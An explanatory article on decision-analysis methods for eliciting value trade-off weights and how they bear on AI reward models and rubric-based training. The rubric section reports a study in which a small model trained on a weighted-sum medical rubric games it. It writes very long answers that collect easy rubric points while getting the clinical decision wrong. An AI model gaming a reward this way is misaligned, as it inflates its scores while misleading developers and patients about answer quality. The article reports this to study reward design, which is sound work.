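# Collecting value trade-offs for AI: what decision analysis shows about asking people for weights

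## What is a trade-off weight, and where does AI training use one?

A trade-off weight is a number that expresses how much a gain on one aspect of an option is worth compared with gains on its other aspects. Decision analysts, who help people make hard choices by breaking them into parts, have used such weights for decades to compare houses, energy policies and traffic plans. AI developers now depend on them too, because they train and grade their systems on human judgments that mix several values, such as accuracy, safety and brevity.

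Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks an AI system whether he can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. Answer A contains no factual errors and takes 5 minutes to read. Answer B contains two factual errors and takes 2 minutes. Each leaves out one safety warning that a doctor would have given. A is more accurate and B is quicker to read, so ranking them requires some view of how many minutes of reading an avoided error is worth. Someone who picks A has decided that avoiding two errors matters more than saving three minutes, whether or not they would put it that way. Decision analysts use the term "value trade-off" for how much of one attribute a person would give up for a stated gain on another. An attribute is one respect in which options differ, and people who evaluate AI systems usually call it a criterion.

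Developers already face this choice. HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations that graders score against physicians' checklists. It can favour long answers, which have more chances to satisfy a checklist item. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, therefore corrects the scores for length. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for answers below 2,000. Before the correction, GPT-5.1 Instant scores 50.8 with answers averaging 2,208 characters, and GPT-5.3 Instant scores 47.9 with answers averaging 1,724. After it, both score 49.6.

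Such a rate can also reverse a ranking. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, applies the same procedure to HealthBench Hard, where the rate is 3.92 points per 500 characters. After the correction, KMed-31B scores 25.25 and GPT-5.6-sol scores 41.21. Their answers averaged roughly 4,100 and 1,700 characters, which implies that KMed-31B led before the correction, by about 42 to 39. OpenAI estimated these rates by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. This is a reasonable way to remove an artefact of the scoring, but it also settles a trade-off without asking patients or doctors what brevity is worth to them.

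### The additive value model

The ibuprofen example needs three attributes, each with a stated range.

| Attribute | Worst level | Best level | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Missing safety warnings | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading time | 6 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |

The usual way to combine them is the additive value model, here in the form that Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives it:

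$$v(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, v_i(x_i), \qquad 0 \le v_i(x_i) \le 1, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Here $x_i$ is the level that option $x$ reaches on attribute $i$. The function $v_i$ turns that level into a value, with 0 for the worst level in the range and 1 for the best, and $w_i$ is the weight. The value function need not be a straight line. In a house-buying example in *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017), the buyer values a drop from £220,000 to £180,000 more than a drop from £160,000 to £120,000. Straight lines are adequate for the medical answers, and they give answer A values of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 on the three attributes and answer B values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

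A reader whose weights are 0.5 for errors, 0.3 for warnings and 0.2 for reading time scores A at 0.69 and B at 0.56. A reader in more of a hurry, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, scores A at 0.53 and B at 0.62. The two readers agree on every fact about the answers but prefer different ones, because A scores higher only when the weight on errors is more than 1.2 times the weight on reading time.

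### Why a weight needs a range

The first reader's weight of 0.5 is the value of going from 4 errors to 0, and the weight of 0.2 is the value of going from 6 minutes to 1. Pöyhönen defines an attribute weight this way, by the change from the worst level to the best. Dividing by the ranges gives 0.125 per error and 0.04 per minute, so this reader would accept about three extra minutes to avoid one error. Morton likens weights to exchange rates between currencies, which are also meaningless unless the units are specified.

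If all the answers on offer instead take between 1 and 3 minutes, the best possible gain on reading time shrinks from five minutes to two, though the reader's tastes have not changed. To reflect the same tastes, the weight on reading time has to fall from 0.2 to about 0.09 and the weight on errors has to rise to about 0.57, with the three weights still summing to 1. A reader who kept the old weights would in effect be willing to spend only 1.25 minutes to avoid an error. Experiments can test whether people make this adjustment.

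This is why decision analysts distrust questions about importance. Morton's example of an ill-formed question is "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" People can answer it without saying how much money they would give up to save a given number of lives. The price they would pay for a safety feature that saves that many lives specifies the trade-off. Pöyhönen imagines a job-seeker whose most important goal is a high salary, but who would still turn down a job that paid 10 Finnish marks more and was worse in other ways. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, tells analysts to consider the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion as well as the criterion's relative importance.

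### When adding up is legitimate

The additive model also depends on preferential independence, which roughly means that a person can judge performance on one attribute without knowing how the option performs on the others. For two attributes, the Reidemeister condition is an exact test, which the medical answers can illustrate. Suppose that, for one person, cutting errors from 4 to 3 exactly makes up for reading time rising from 1 minute to 3, and also for a rise from 4 minutes to 6. Suppose too that cutting errors from 1 to 0 makes up for the rise from 1 minute to 3. If the person's values are additive, cutting errors from 1 to 0 must also make up for the rise from 4 minutes to 6. If it doesn't, no choice of weights can reproduce the person's preferences.

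The independence assumption can fail in the example. If one of the factual errors is recommending the wrong medicine, a careful warning about that medicine's side effects is worth very little. The value of a warning then depends on the errors, so a fixed weight on warnings will be wrong for some answers. Sometimes an analyst can fix the model by choosing better attributes. Morton describes a house buyer who wants a park and a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about either once the other is there. Replacing both with "facilities for exercise" solves the problem. In other cases the values have to be multiplied. Zero years of life are worth nothing however good the health, so health economists multiply length of life by its quality. Pöyhönen says that the independence assumption often does not hold and that most analysts never check it. They use the additive form because it is simple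 and its weights are easy to interpret.

### Overall and separate questions

There are two broad ways to find out what someone values in the medical answers. A holistic question asks for one overall judgment, such as which answer is better or how good an answer is out of ten. In decomposed elicitation, people consider errors, warnings and reading time separately and say how much each range is worth, and a formula then combines their judgments. A holistic judgment can take account of the useless warning about the wrong medicine, but it hides the trade-off, possibly even from the person making it.

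Comparing the two approaches requires two standards, reliability and validity. Reliability is agreement between repeated measurements of the same judgment, such as when an annotator rates the same pair of answers again a month later. Validity is whether the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains how a measurement can be reliable without being valid. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same ratings every time, so repeating the question would not reveal that the ratings measure something other than what the developer asked about.

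### Reward models: the weights stay implicit

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually have people compare pairs of responses. They use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any response a score. The language model then learns by trial and error to produce responses that score highly.

The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $q$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

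$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(q,y_1) - r(q,y_2)$$

The function $r$ assigns each response its reward, and $d$ is the difference between the two rewards. The fraction is the logistic function, which maps any difference to a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. Fitting the model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only differences, adding 100 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the reward of a single response has no absolute meaning.

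This has no separate terms for errors, warnings or minutes. Whatever trade-offs the annotators made are mixed together inside $r$. Suppose each reader's reward is ten times the value computed earlier. The first reader would choose answer A about 79% of the time and the hurried reader about 29%. If they contribute equally, A wins 54% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward model rates the two answers as nearly equal, although neither reader does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the assumptions that rule out such a case, including that a single scalar determines preferences and that annotators do not differ, and adds that real data often violate them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) also starts from the possibility that no single score function fits the true pattern of choices.

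A single choice also carries little information about weights. Even if an annotator is perfectly consistent, a preference for A over B shows only that the weight on errors is more than 1.2 times the weight on time. Estimating the ratio more precisely takes many pairs in which accuracy and length vary separately, and preference data may not contain them. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format and miss subtle differences in truthfulness.

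### Rubrics: the weights are on the page

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training signal for medical and scientific questions. A language model acting as judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the normalised weighted sum

$$r(q,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(q,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

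with $c_j = 1$ if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. This is the additive value model with yes-or-no attributes. Some rubrics also give negative weights to undesirable properties. In the version that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a response earns those points by avoiding the property.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the criteria and label each one, then set the weights by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, a common mistake to avoid. With these weights, a response can fully make up for missing an Essential item by meeting one more Important item and one more Optional item. The labels don't show whether a physician would accept that exchange, because they are judgments of importance, although a yes-or-no criterion at least has a definite range, from unmet to met. *WHBench*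 (2026), a benchmark on women's health, sets its trade-offs more deliberately. One of its safety criteria runs from −5 for failure to +6 for a pass, a range of 11 points, while a formatting criterion carries only −1, so that good layout cannot make up for a dangerous answer.

The written weight may still differ from the effective one. Many judges return a continuous score for each criterion. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a criterion's real influence is then its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that meet it and responses that do not. A judge that is more confident about missing warnings than about factual errors has a larger gap for warnings, so warnings count for more even when the weights are equal. This is the range problem again, because the gap acts as the criterion's range. Rescaling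 every criterion to the same gap made the rankings worse in their tests. With Mistral-7B as judge, the share of response groups in fully correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because rescaling magnifies the noise in criteria with small gaps.

Preferential independence can fail here too, and the model then learns to exploit the failure. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a weighted-sum medical rubric. Its score for rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on held-out physician-written criteria, which ask whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. It had learned to make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. Changing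 the weights did not help (25.3). Grouping the same criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the score to 34.9, still well below the untrained model's. A language model did this scoring, not clinicians, but the comparison suggests that the problem came from adding the criteria together, which better weights could not have fixed.

### Preferences that form during the answer

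The readers' weights may not exist until someone asks for them. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often build a preference while they are answering. In one experiment, people considered two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. The two questions should give the same ranking, but lives saved, which people regard as the more important attribute, counted for far more when people chose than when they filled in a number. Slovic applies the idea to decisions that are complex, important and perhaps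 unfamiliar, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Neither answer A nor answer B is clearly better, and few people have ever considered how many minutes of reading a factual error is worth, so the weight they give may depend partly on how they are asked.

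## How do the main elicitation protocols work?

People may form their preferences while they answer, so the exact question matters. Decision analysts have about half a dozen standard protocols for eliciting weights. Each can recover the weights of the first reader above (0.5 for factual errors, 0.3 for missing warnings and 0.2 for reading time) if the reader answers exactly as the theory assumes. Real people don't answer that way, and the protocols bias their answers in different ways.

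### Direct rating and point allocation

In direct rating, the reader scores each attribute separately. The analyst asks, "From 0 to 10, how important is it to you that an answer has no factual errors?" and then asks the same about missing warnings and reading time. If the reader says 10, 6 and 4, dividing each rating by the total of 20 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In point allocation, the analyst asks the reader to divide 100 points among the three attributes, and the reader might give them 50, 30 and 20. People using point allocation make the numbers add up to 100 themselves, while in direct rating the analyst rescales them afterwards (Bottomley and Doyle, 2013).

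Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), in *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*, found that direct rating and point allocation give very different profiles of weights from the most to the least important attribute. The fixed total in point allocation is probably part of the reason. In direct rating, a high score for one attribute doesn't lower the others, so a reader who cares about all three can answer 9, 8 and 6, which gives fairly even weights of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. In point allocation, every extra point for errors has to come from warnings or reading time, which forces the reader to differentiate between the attributes.

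John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, suspected that sharing out points causes a further problem by drawing attention to the differences between weights, when the additive model depends on their ratios. Someone who gives one improvement 50 points and another 30 sees a gap of 20, but may not notice that they have called the first 1.67 times as valuable as the second. Nobody had tested this idea at the time.

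Bottomley and colleagues also collected people's weights twice and applied both sets to simulated options. The two sets led to the same option 88% of the time with direct rating, but only 74% of the time with point allocation. The fixed total may again be the reason. If a reader using direct rating lowers errors from 10 to 8, the ratio of warnings to reading time stays at 6 to 4. In point allocation, a reader who takes 10 points from errors has to give them to something else, and may distribute them differently on another day. People also preferred direct rating.

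Plain importance questions are weak in either format because they specify no range. Pape (2020), in *Prioritising Data Items for Business Analytics*, gives the example of payroll. Paying staff is vital to a company, but most Western companies already do it well enough that improving it would bring little benefit. Pape adds that people interpret the scale differently, so one person's 5 out of 10 may differ from another's.

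### SMART

Ward Edwards's Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique (SMART) starts from the least important attribute. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues used it for problems such as managing land use and choosing between school bussing plans under a court order. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) describes its two steps in a version that includes the attributes' ranges.

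The reader first ranks three improvements: going from four factual errors to none, from two missing warnings to none, and from six minutes of reading to one. Suppose reading time comes last. The analyst then asks, "If the improvement in reading time is worth 10 points, how many points are the others worth?" The reader gives 25 to errors and 15 to warnings. The total is 50, so the weights are again 0.5 for errors, 0.3 for warnings and 0.2 for reading time.

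But people rarely answer 15 and 25. Pöyhönen found that people who start from 10 tend to use multiples of 10. A reader who says 10, 20 and 30 gets weights of 0.17 for reading time, 0.33 for warnings and 0.50 for errors. These weights make one avoided error worth 3.75 minutes of reading, when the reader's true figure is about three.

The rounded answers also contain no more information than the ranking did. John and Edwards list a formula that turns ranks straight into weights:

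$$w_i = \frac{n + 1 - R_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attributes and $R_i$ is the rank of attribute $i$, with 1 being the most important. For three attributes, the formula gives 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, the same weights as 30, 20 and 10 points. A second formula, based on the reciprocals of the ranks, gives 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. John and Edwards saw little reason to prefer either. Edwards and Barron later proposed SMARTER, a version of SMART that uses only the ranking. This saves effort, but a reader who would give up almost anything to avoid errors gets the same weights as one who ranks the attributes the same way but only slightly prefers avoiding errors.

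### Swing weighting

Swing weighting begins with an imaginary bad option. The analyst says, "Imagine an answer with four factual errors and two missing warnings that takes six minutes to read. You can move one of these to its best level. Which would you change first?" The reader chooses the errors, so fixing them gets 100 points. The analyst then asks which improvement the reader would want next, and how many points it is worth compared with the 100. The reader gives 60 points to supplying both warnings and then 40 to cutting the reading time to one minute.

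The points add up to 200, so the weights are

$$w_{\text{errors}} = \frac{100}{200} = 0.50, \qquad w_{\text{warnings}} = \frac{60}{200} = 0.30, \qquad w_{\text{time}} = \frac{40}{200} = 0.20$$

Removing four errors is worth 100 points, so if values are linear, each error is worth 25 points. Saving five minutes is worth 40 points, so each minute is worth 8. One factual error is therefore worth 25/8 = 3.125 minutes of reading.

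The main argument for this method is that the question includes the range. It helps if the range is also realistic. When Pape asked people to weight business decisions, he defined each swing as the improvement from an average organisation to one in the top 10%, so that everyone had roughly the same change in mind. An analyst could do something similar with medical answers by using a typical answer and a very good one as the ends of the scale.

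Starting from 10 at the bottom or 100 at the top can lead to different weights, because people tend to move away from the starting number in roughly even steps. In theory the starting number makes no difference, since only the ratios count. Pöyhönen illustrates the effect with a person who gives four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 points in SMART but 70, 80, 90 and 100 in swing weighting, so the top attribute gets a weight of 0.50 in SMART and 0.29 in swing weighting. In *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (2001), ratings that started from 100 were somewhat more repeatable than direct ratings, and both were considerably more repeatable than ratings that started from 10.

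### Trade-offs and prices

In Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's trade-off method, people compare options instead of assigning points. The analyst describes two hypothetical options that differ on only two attributes, and the person adjusts one of the levels until the options are equally attractive.

This makes it a good test of the swing weights. The analyst can ask, "Answer C has two factual errors and takes 2 minutes to read. Answer D has one error. They are otherwise the same. How long could D take before you liked them equally?" If an error is worth 3.125 minutes, as the swing weights imply, the reader should say 5.125 minutes. If the reader says 4 minutes, an error is worth only 2 minutes, and the weight on errors should be 1.6 times the weight on reading time, rather than the 2.5 times given by the swing answers. The analyst can't tell which of the reader's responses is wrong, but can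 show the reader that they conflict.

The method can also produce weights by itself. Suppose the reader does say 5.125 minutes. Since C and D are equally good, their values are equal:

$$0.5\,w_{\text{errors}} + 0.8\,w_{\text{time}} = 0.75\,w_{\text{errors}} + 0.175\,w_{\text{time}}$$

The numbers in front of the weights are the values of two errors, two minutes, one error and 5.125 minutes on their 0-to-1 scales. Solving the equation gives $w_{\text{errors}} = 2.5\,w_{\text{time}}$. A second question compares warnings with time. The reader considers a 2-minute answer with one missing warning as good as a 5.75-minute answer with none, so $w_{\text{warnings}} = 1.5\,w_{\text{time}}$. The three weights must sum to 1, so they are 0.5 for errors, 0.3 for warnings and 0.2 for time.

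This precision comes with practical difficulties. The analyst has to know in advance which attribute the person should adjust. Removing all four errors is worth 12.5 minutes to this reader, but the reading-time scale covers only five, so no level on it would balance the two options. Adjusting the number of errors doesn't work well either, because saving five minutes is worth 1.6 errors and errors come only in whole numbers. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had this problem when they asked people to treat attributes such as job security as continuous scales, so they advised caution about their trade-off weights.

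The result also depends on the value functions. Suppose this reader barely notices the difference between one minute and two but finds anything over five minutes exhausting, so that 2 minutes has a value of 0.95 and 5.125 minutes a value of 0.45. The same answer about C and D then implies that errors weigh twice as much as reading time, not 2.5 times as much. Of the five methods that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen compared, only the trade-off method produces weights that depend on the shape of these functions.

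Pricing out replaces the second attribute with money. The analyst asks, "How much more would you pay for an answer with no factual errors than for one with four, if they were otherwise the same?" The reader says £5, then £3 for the warnings and £2 for the reading time. Dividing each amount by the £10 total gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. John and Edwards note that this is a trade-off method in which money serves as the most important attribute, and that people find some changes hard to price. Pricing out may also measure something different from the other methods. In a 1991 experiment by Borcherding and colleagues, described by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, its weights did not correlate with those from SMART, swing weighting or trade-offs, while SMART and swing weighting agreed best with each other.

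### The analytic hierarchy process

In Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP), people compare the attributes two at a time, saying which is more important and by how much. They rate the difference with a whole number from 1 to 9, where 1 means "equally important", 3 "slightly more important", 5 "strongly", 7 "very strongly" and 9 "extremely".

The reader's true ratios are 1.67 for errors against warnings, 2.5 for errors against reading time and 1.5 for warnings against reading time. None of them is a whole number, so the reader has to round, and might say 2, 3 and 2. The analyst enters these in a matrix, with the attributes in the same order in the rows and columns and reciprocals below the diagonal:

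$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/3 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

These answers conflict slightly. If errors are twice as important as warnings, and warnings twice as important as reading time, errors should be four times as important as reading time, not three. The usual way to find a compromise is to take the principal eigenvector of the matrix. This is the set of weights $w$ for which

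$$A w = \lambda w$$

with the largest possible $\lambda$. With perfectly consistent answers, multiplying the matrix by the true weights returns those weights times the number of attributes, so $\lambda$ is 3. For inconsistent answers, a computer can start with equal weights, multiply them by the matrix, rescale them to sum to 1 and repeat until they stop changing. The first round gives 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16, and the process settles at 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, with $\lambda$ at 3.009. The small excess over 3 is the basis of AHP's consistency ratio.

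Rounding alone has raised the value of an avoided error from 3.125 to 4.1 minutes of reading. The whole-number scale is coarsest at low ratios, where people make fine distinctions. With two attributes, moving from a ratio of 1 to 2 raises the larger weight from 0.50 to 0.67, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it only from 0.89 to 0.90. Salo and Hämäläinen therefore proposed a "balanced" scale with the values 1, 1.22, 1.50, 1.86, 2.33, 3, 4, 5.67 and 9, which spaces the weights evenly. On that scale the reader could answer 1.50, 2.33 and 1.50, giving weights of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21 and a value of 2.9 minutes for an avoided error.

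That improvement assumes that people choose their answers by the numbers. If they go by the words instead, the ratio recorded for an answer depends on the scale. "Strongly more important" stands for a ratio of 5 on Saaty's scale and 2.33 on the balanced one, yet Pöyhönen reports that people used the phrase about equally often with both, in 22% of comparisons on Saaty's scale and 18% on the balanced one.

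Such differences can change decisions. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recruited 407 people online, most of them students, and had them think of three jobs they might realistically take and choose two to five attributes for comparing them. Each person then weighted the attributes with direct weighting, SMART, swing weighting, trade-offs and AHP, in random order. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of them and gave the same complete order for 56%, so even with only three jobs, the recommended job depended on the method for nearly a third of these people. They were about equally satisfied with the scores from each method, so asking them which result felt right would not have resolved the disagreement.

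### Working back from overall judgments

An analyst can also infer weights without asking about attributes. The reader rates complete answers, and the analyst works out which weights would produce those ratings. Market researchers call this conjoint analysis when they design the options for the purpose. The attributes have to vary separately across the answers, and four well-chosen answers are enough for the example.

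| Factual errors | Missing warnings | Reading time | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 100 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 minutes | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 minutes | 30 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 minute | 20 |

An attribute's weight is the average rating of the answers at its best level minus the average at its worst. The two answers without errors average 75 and the two with four errors average 25, so errors get a weight of 50. The same calculation gives 30 for warnings and 20 for reading time. Barron and Person developed this approach, called HOPE (holistic orthogonal parameter estimation), and John and Edwards show that it is a special case of regression.

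Such a small design depends heavily on the additive model. Suppose the reader thinks warnings are useless in an answer full of errors, and so rates the answer with four errors and no missing warnings at 0 instead of 30. The calculation now gives 65, 15 and 35, which rescales to a weight of 0.30 on reading time, although the reader's view of reading time has not changed. Asking for ratings of all eight combinations of best and worst levels would reveal the problem.

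Complete designs soon become too large. Slovic's 1969 study of how stockbrokers judge companies had 11 factors with two levels each, which make 2,048 combinations. He assumed that interactions among three or more factors were negligible, so he needed ratings of only 128. Barron and Person cut a problem with five attributes at four levels each from 1,024 options to 15.

When the analyst uses existing options instead of designing them, the attributes are often correlated, which makes the weights ambiguous. If the longer answers in a collection also have fewer errors, a high rating could reflect either length or accuracy. John and Edwards warn that different statistical measures of importance may then contradict each other completely. Ordinary regression weights also become unstable, so a new sample of ratings could produce quite different weights. This matters for AI feedback because annotators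 usually judge whatever responses a model produces.

If people choose between options rather than rating them, the analyst can use the Bradley–Terry model again, with the difference in reward $d$ replaced by a difference in weighted value between options $A$ and $B$:

$$d = s \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \left[ v_i(A) - v_i(B) \right]$$

The number $s$ is 0 if the person is purely guessing and increases the more consistently they follow the weights. The weights are now explicit, but each choice still provides little information about them. Schneider, van Hout and colleagues (2022) note in *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* that health economists need hundreds or even thousands of participants to derive values from overall judgments of health states.

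Health economists call overall judgments "decompositional", because the analyst breaks them down afterwards, and separate questions about attributes "compositional". This is confusing, because Schneider and colleagues use "compositional" for what decision analysts call decomposed elicitation.

### The cost in questions

The number of answers grows at very different rates as attributes increase.

| Protocol | Answers for $n$ attributes | 3 | 5 | 10 |
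|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating, point allocation or pricing out | $n$ | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| SMART or swing weighting, after a ranking | $n-1$ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Trade-offs | $n-1$ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| AHP | $n(n-1)/2$ | 3 | 10 | 45 |
| Overall ratings, bare minimum | $n+1$ | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Overall ratings, every best–worst combination | $2^n$ | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |

Some answers take more effort than the counts indicate. A single trade-off answer may require several rounds of adjustment, and the analyst also needs the value functions. With only the minimum number of overall ratings, the analyst can't estimate the noise in the person's judgments, and the person has to consider all $n$ attributes in every rating. AHP's extra comparisons do provide a check, since two of the three answers in the example would have been enough to calculate the weights.

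A rubric with 20 criteria would need 190 AHP comparisons. Analysts usually reduce this number by grouping the criteria in a value tree, weighting them within each group and then weighting the groups. With four groups of five, 46 comparisons are enough. The analyst then multiplies each criterion's weight within its group by the group's weight to get its final weight. If errors and warnings form a group called "safety" with a weight of 0.8, and errors have a weight of 0.625 within that group, the final weight on errors is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

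### Online, without an analyst

These protocols developed in meetings where an analyst could explain the question and notice a strange answer. According to *A survey-based priority elicitation protocol for community-based resource allocation decisions*, the standard questions may demand too much understanding and effort from survey respondents. Several teams have since run swing weighting online and measured the results.

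The OPUF survey that Schneider and colleagues built has a very short swing task. Participants rank five health problems, such as severe pain and being unable to walk, by how much they would want to avoid them. The survey then assigns 100 "health points" to the improvement on the top-ranked problem, and participants use sliders to say how many points the other improvements are worth. In a pilot with 50 British adults, the swing task took 76 seconds on average and the whole survey about seven minutes. Interviews for the original face-to-face version took up to 90 minutes, because interviewers encouraged people to explain and revise their answers.

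The speed may have made answers less consistent. Thirty of the 50 participants gave points that contradicted the ranking they had just made, even without counting ties. Carelessness doesn't explain all of these contradictions, since some people in earlier test interviews had changed their order on purpose when the question changed from which problem was worst to which improvement was worth most. The interface also affected answers. In an earlier version of another task, which showed preset values, about half the participants left the value for "moderate" problems unchanged, so the team removed the presets.

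In *How well do participants understand the questions asked in the Online Personal* Utility Functions approach*, Peasgood, Devlin and colleagues (2025) watched 27 British adults think aloud while completing a version of the approach that covered nine aspects of health and wellbeing. Only four did the swing task as expected. Sixteen had what the researchers considered minor problems, and seven misunderstood the task so badly that their answers could not reflect their preferences. Four people, for instance, took 100 points to mean a complete improvement, and two answered about their own current health.

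Even the minor problems look serious for anyone who wants trade-off weights. Three people rated how likely an improvement was, and one of them doubted that anyone could go from "using a wheelchair to suddenly being 25 again". Eight showed no sign of comparing each improvement with the one worth 100 points. Without that comparison, the number doesn't measure how much of one attribute a person would give up for another.

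Studies with citizens have had similar results. In *Recommendations for online elicitation of swing weights from citizens in environmental decision-making* (2020), 298 people from the Paris region weighted objectives for a new wastewater system, but only 12% followed the swing instructions. Their weights differed significantly from the others', so a survey that doesn't check whether people followed the instructions may report the wrong priorities.

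Aubert, Schmid and Lienert (2023), in *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?*, tested a simpler interface in Switzerland with ten wastewater objectives. It displayed a warning when people rated a lower-ranked objective above a higher-ranked one. Of those who started the plain version, 64.5% finished, compared with 51.4% for a version that added a round of trade-off questions and showed people how the two sets of weights compared. Completion rates were lower when the survey was turned into a game with a story and animal characters, at 50.1% without the extra round and 24.1% with it, although some people left because of a server failure.

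Median times ranged from 42 minutes for the plain version to 65 for the game with the extra round. These sessions also included knowledge tests and explanations of wastewater treatment, so most of that time was not spent on weighting. The nine-aspect health survey better shows how long the task itself takes. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) gave it to 330 people in Germany. The median time was about 14 minutes among those whose answers they analysed. Two weeks later, 257 of the 330 completed it again.

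Peasgood and colleagues concluded that an interviewer should guide people through the OPUF tasks. Participants coped much better with the survey's one overall choice, between the worst possible state of health and being dead. Eighteen of the 27 answered it as expected, and none had a major misunderstanding.

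## Are judgments of one attribute at a time more reliable than overall judgments?

Although an overall choice may be easier to understand, decision analysts have long argued that asking about each attribute separately gives steadier results, because the random errors in the answers partly cancel out. Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, describes random error by imagining someone who rates the same option many times and forgets each rating before giving the next. Cho treats the average of those ratings as the person's judgment and their spread around it as the error.

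### Why errors cancel out

Suppose a reader scores a medical answer from 0 to 100 on five equally important attributes, and the overall score is the average. Each rating has a random error of 10 points. This is a standard deviation, so about two-thirds of repeated ratings would fall within 10 points of the reader's own average. If the reader happens to score the answer too high on one attribute, they may score it too low on another, and the average will be closer to their real judgment than most of the separate ratings are. For $n$ ratings with the same error $\sigma$, and the same correlation $\rho$ between any two errors, the error in the average is

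$$\sigma_V = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If the errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), the average of five ratings has an error of $10/\sqrt{5}$, or about 4.5 points. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the average has an error of about 7.7 points, so most of the benefit of averaging is lost.

The halo effect can produce such a correlation, because a rater's general impression of something often affects their ratings of its individual qualities. An answer's confident tone, for instance, may lead the reader to score it too high on accuracy, completeness and clarity. Each rating has a variance of $10^2 = 100$. Suppose that half of this comes from the general impression and half is specific to the attribute. Averaging five ratings reduces the specific part from 50 to 10, but the part from the general impression stays at 50 because it is the same in every rating. The average therefore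 has a variance of 60, which is an error of about 7.7 points. However many attributes the reader rates, the error can't fall below the square root of 50, or about 7.1 points.

| Number of equally weighted ratings | Error if independent | Error if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 7.4 |

A halo adds to random error only if the reader's impression changes between occasions. If a confident tone impresses the reader each time, all five ratings will be too high on both days, and they will look reliable in the retest.

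Unequal weights also reduce the benefit of averaging. With three attributes and the first reader's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, independent errors of 10 points on each attribute give a total error of 6.2 points, compared with 5.8 for equal weights. If one attribute had all the weight, the total error would be 10 points.

### Adding the error in the weights

A rubric's weights stay the same from one answer to the next, so they add no random error. Weights that people supply do add some, since, as Bottomley and colleagues found, they change when people give them again. Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991), in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, studied how random errors build up in an additive model, and set out the conditions under which its results are still more consistent than overall judgments. Cho uses a simple formula for the combined error:

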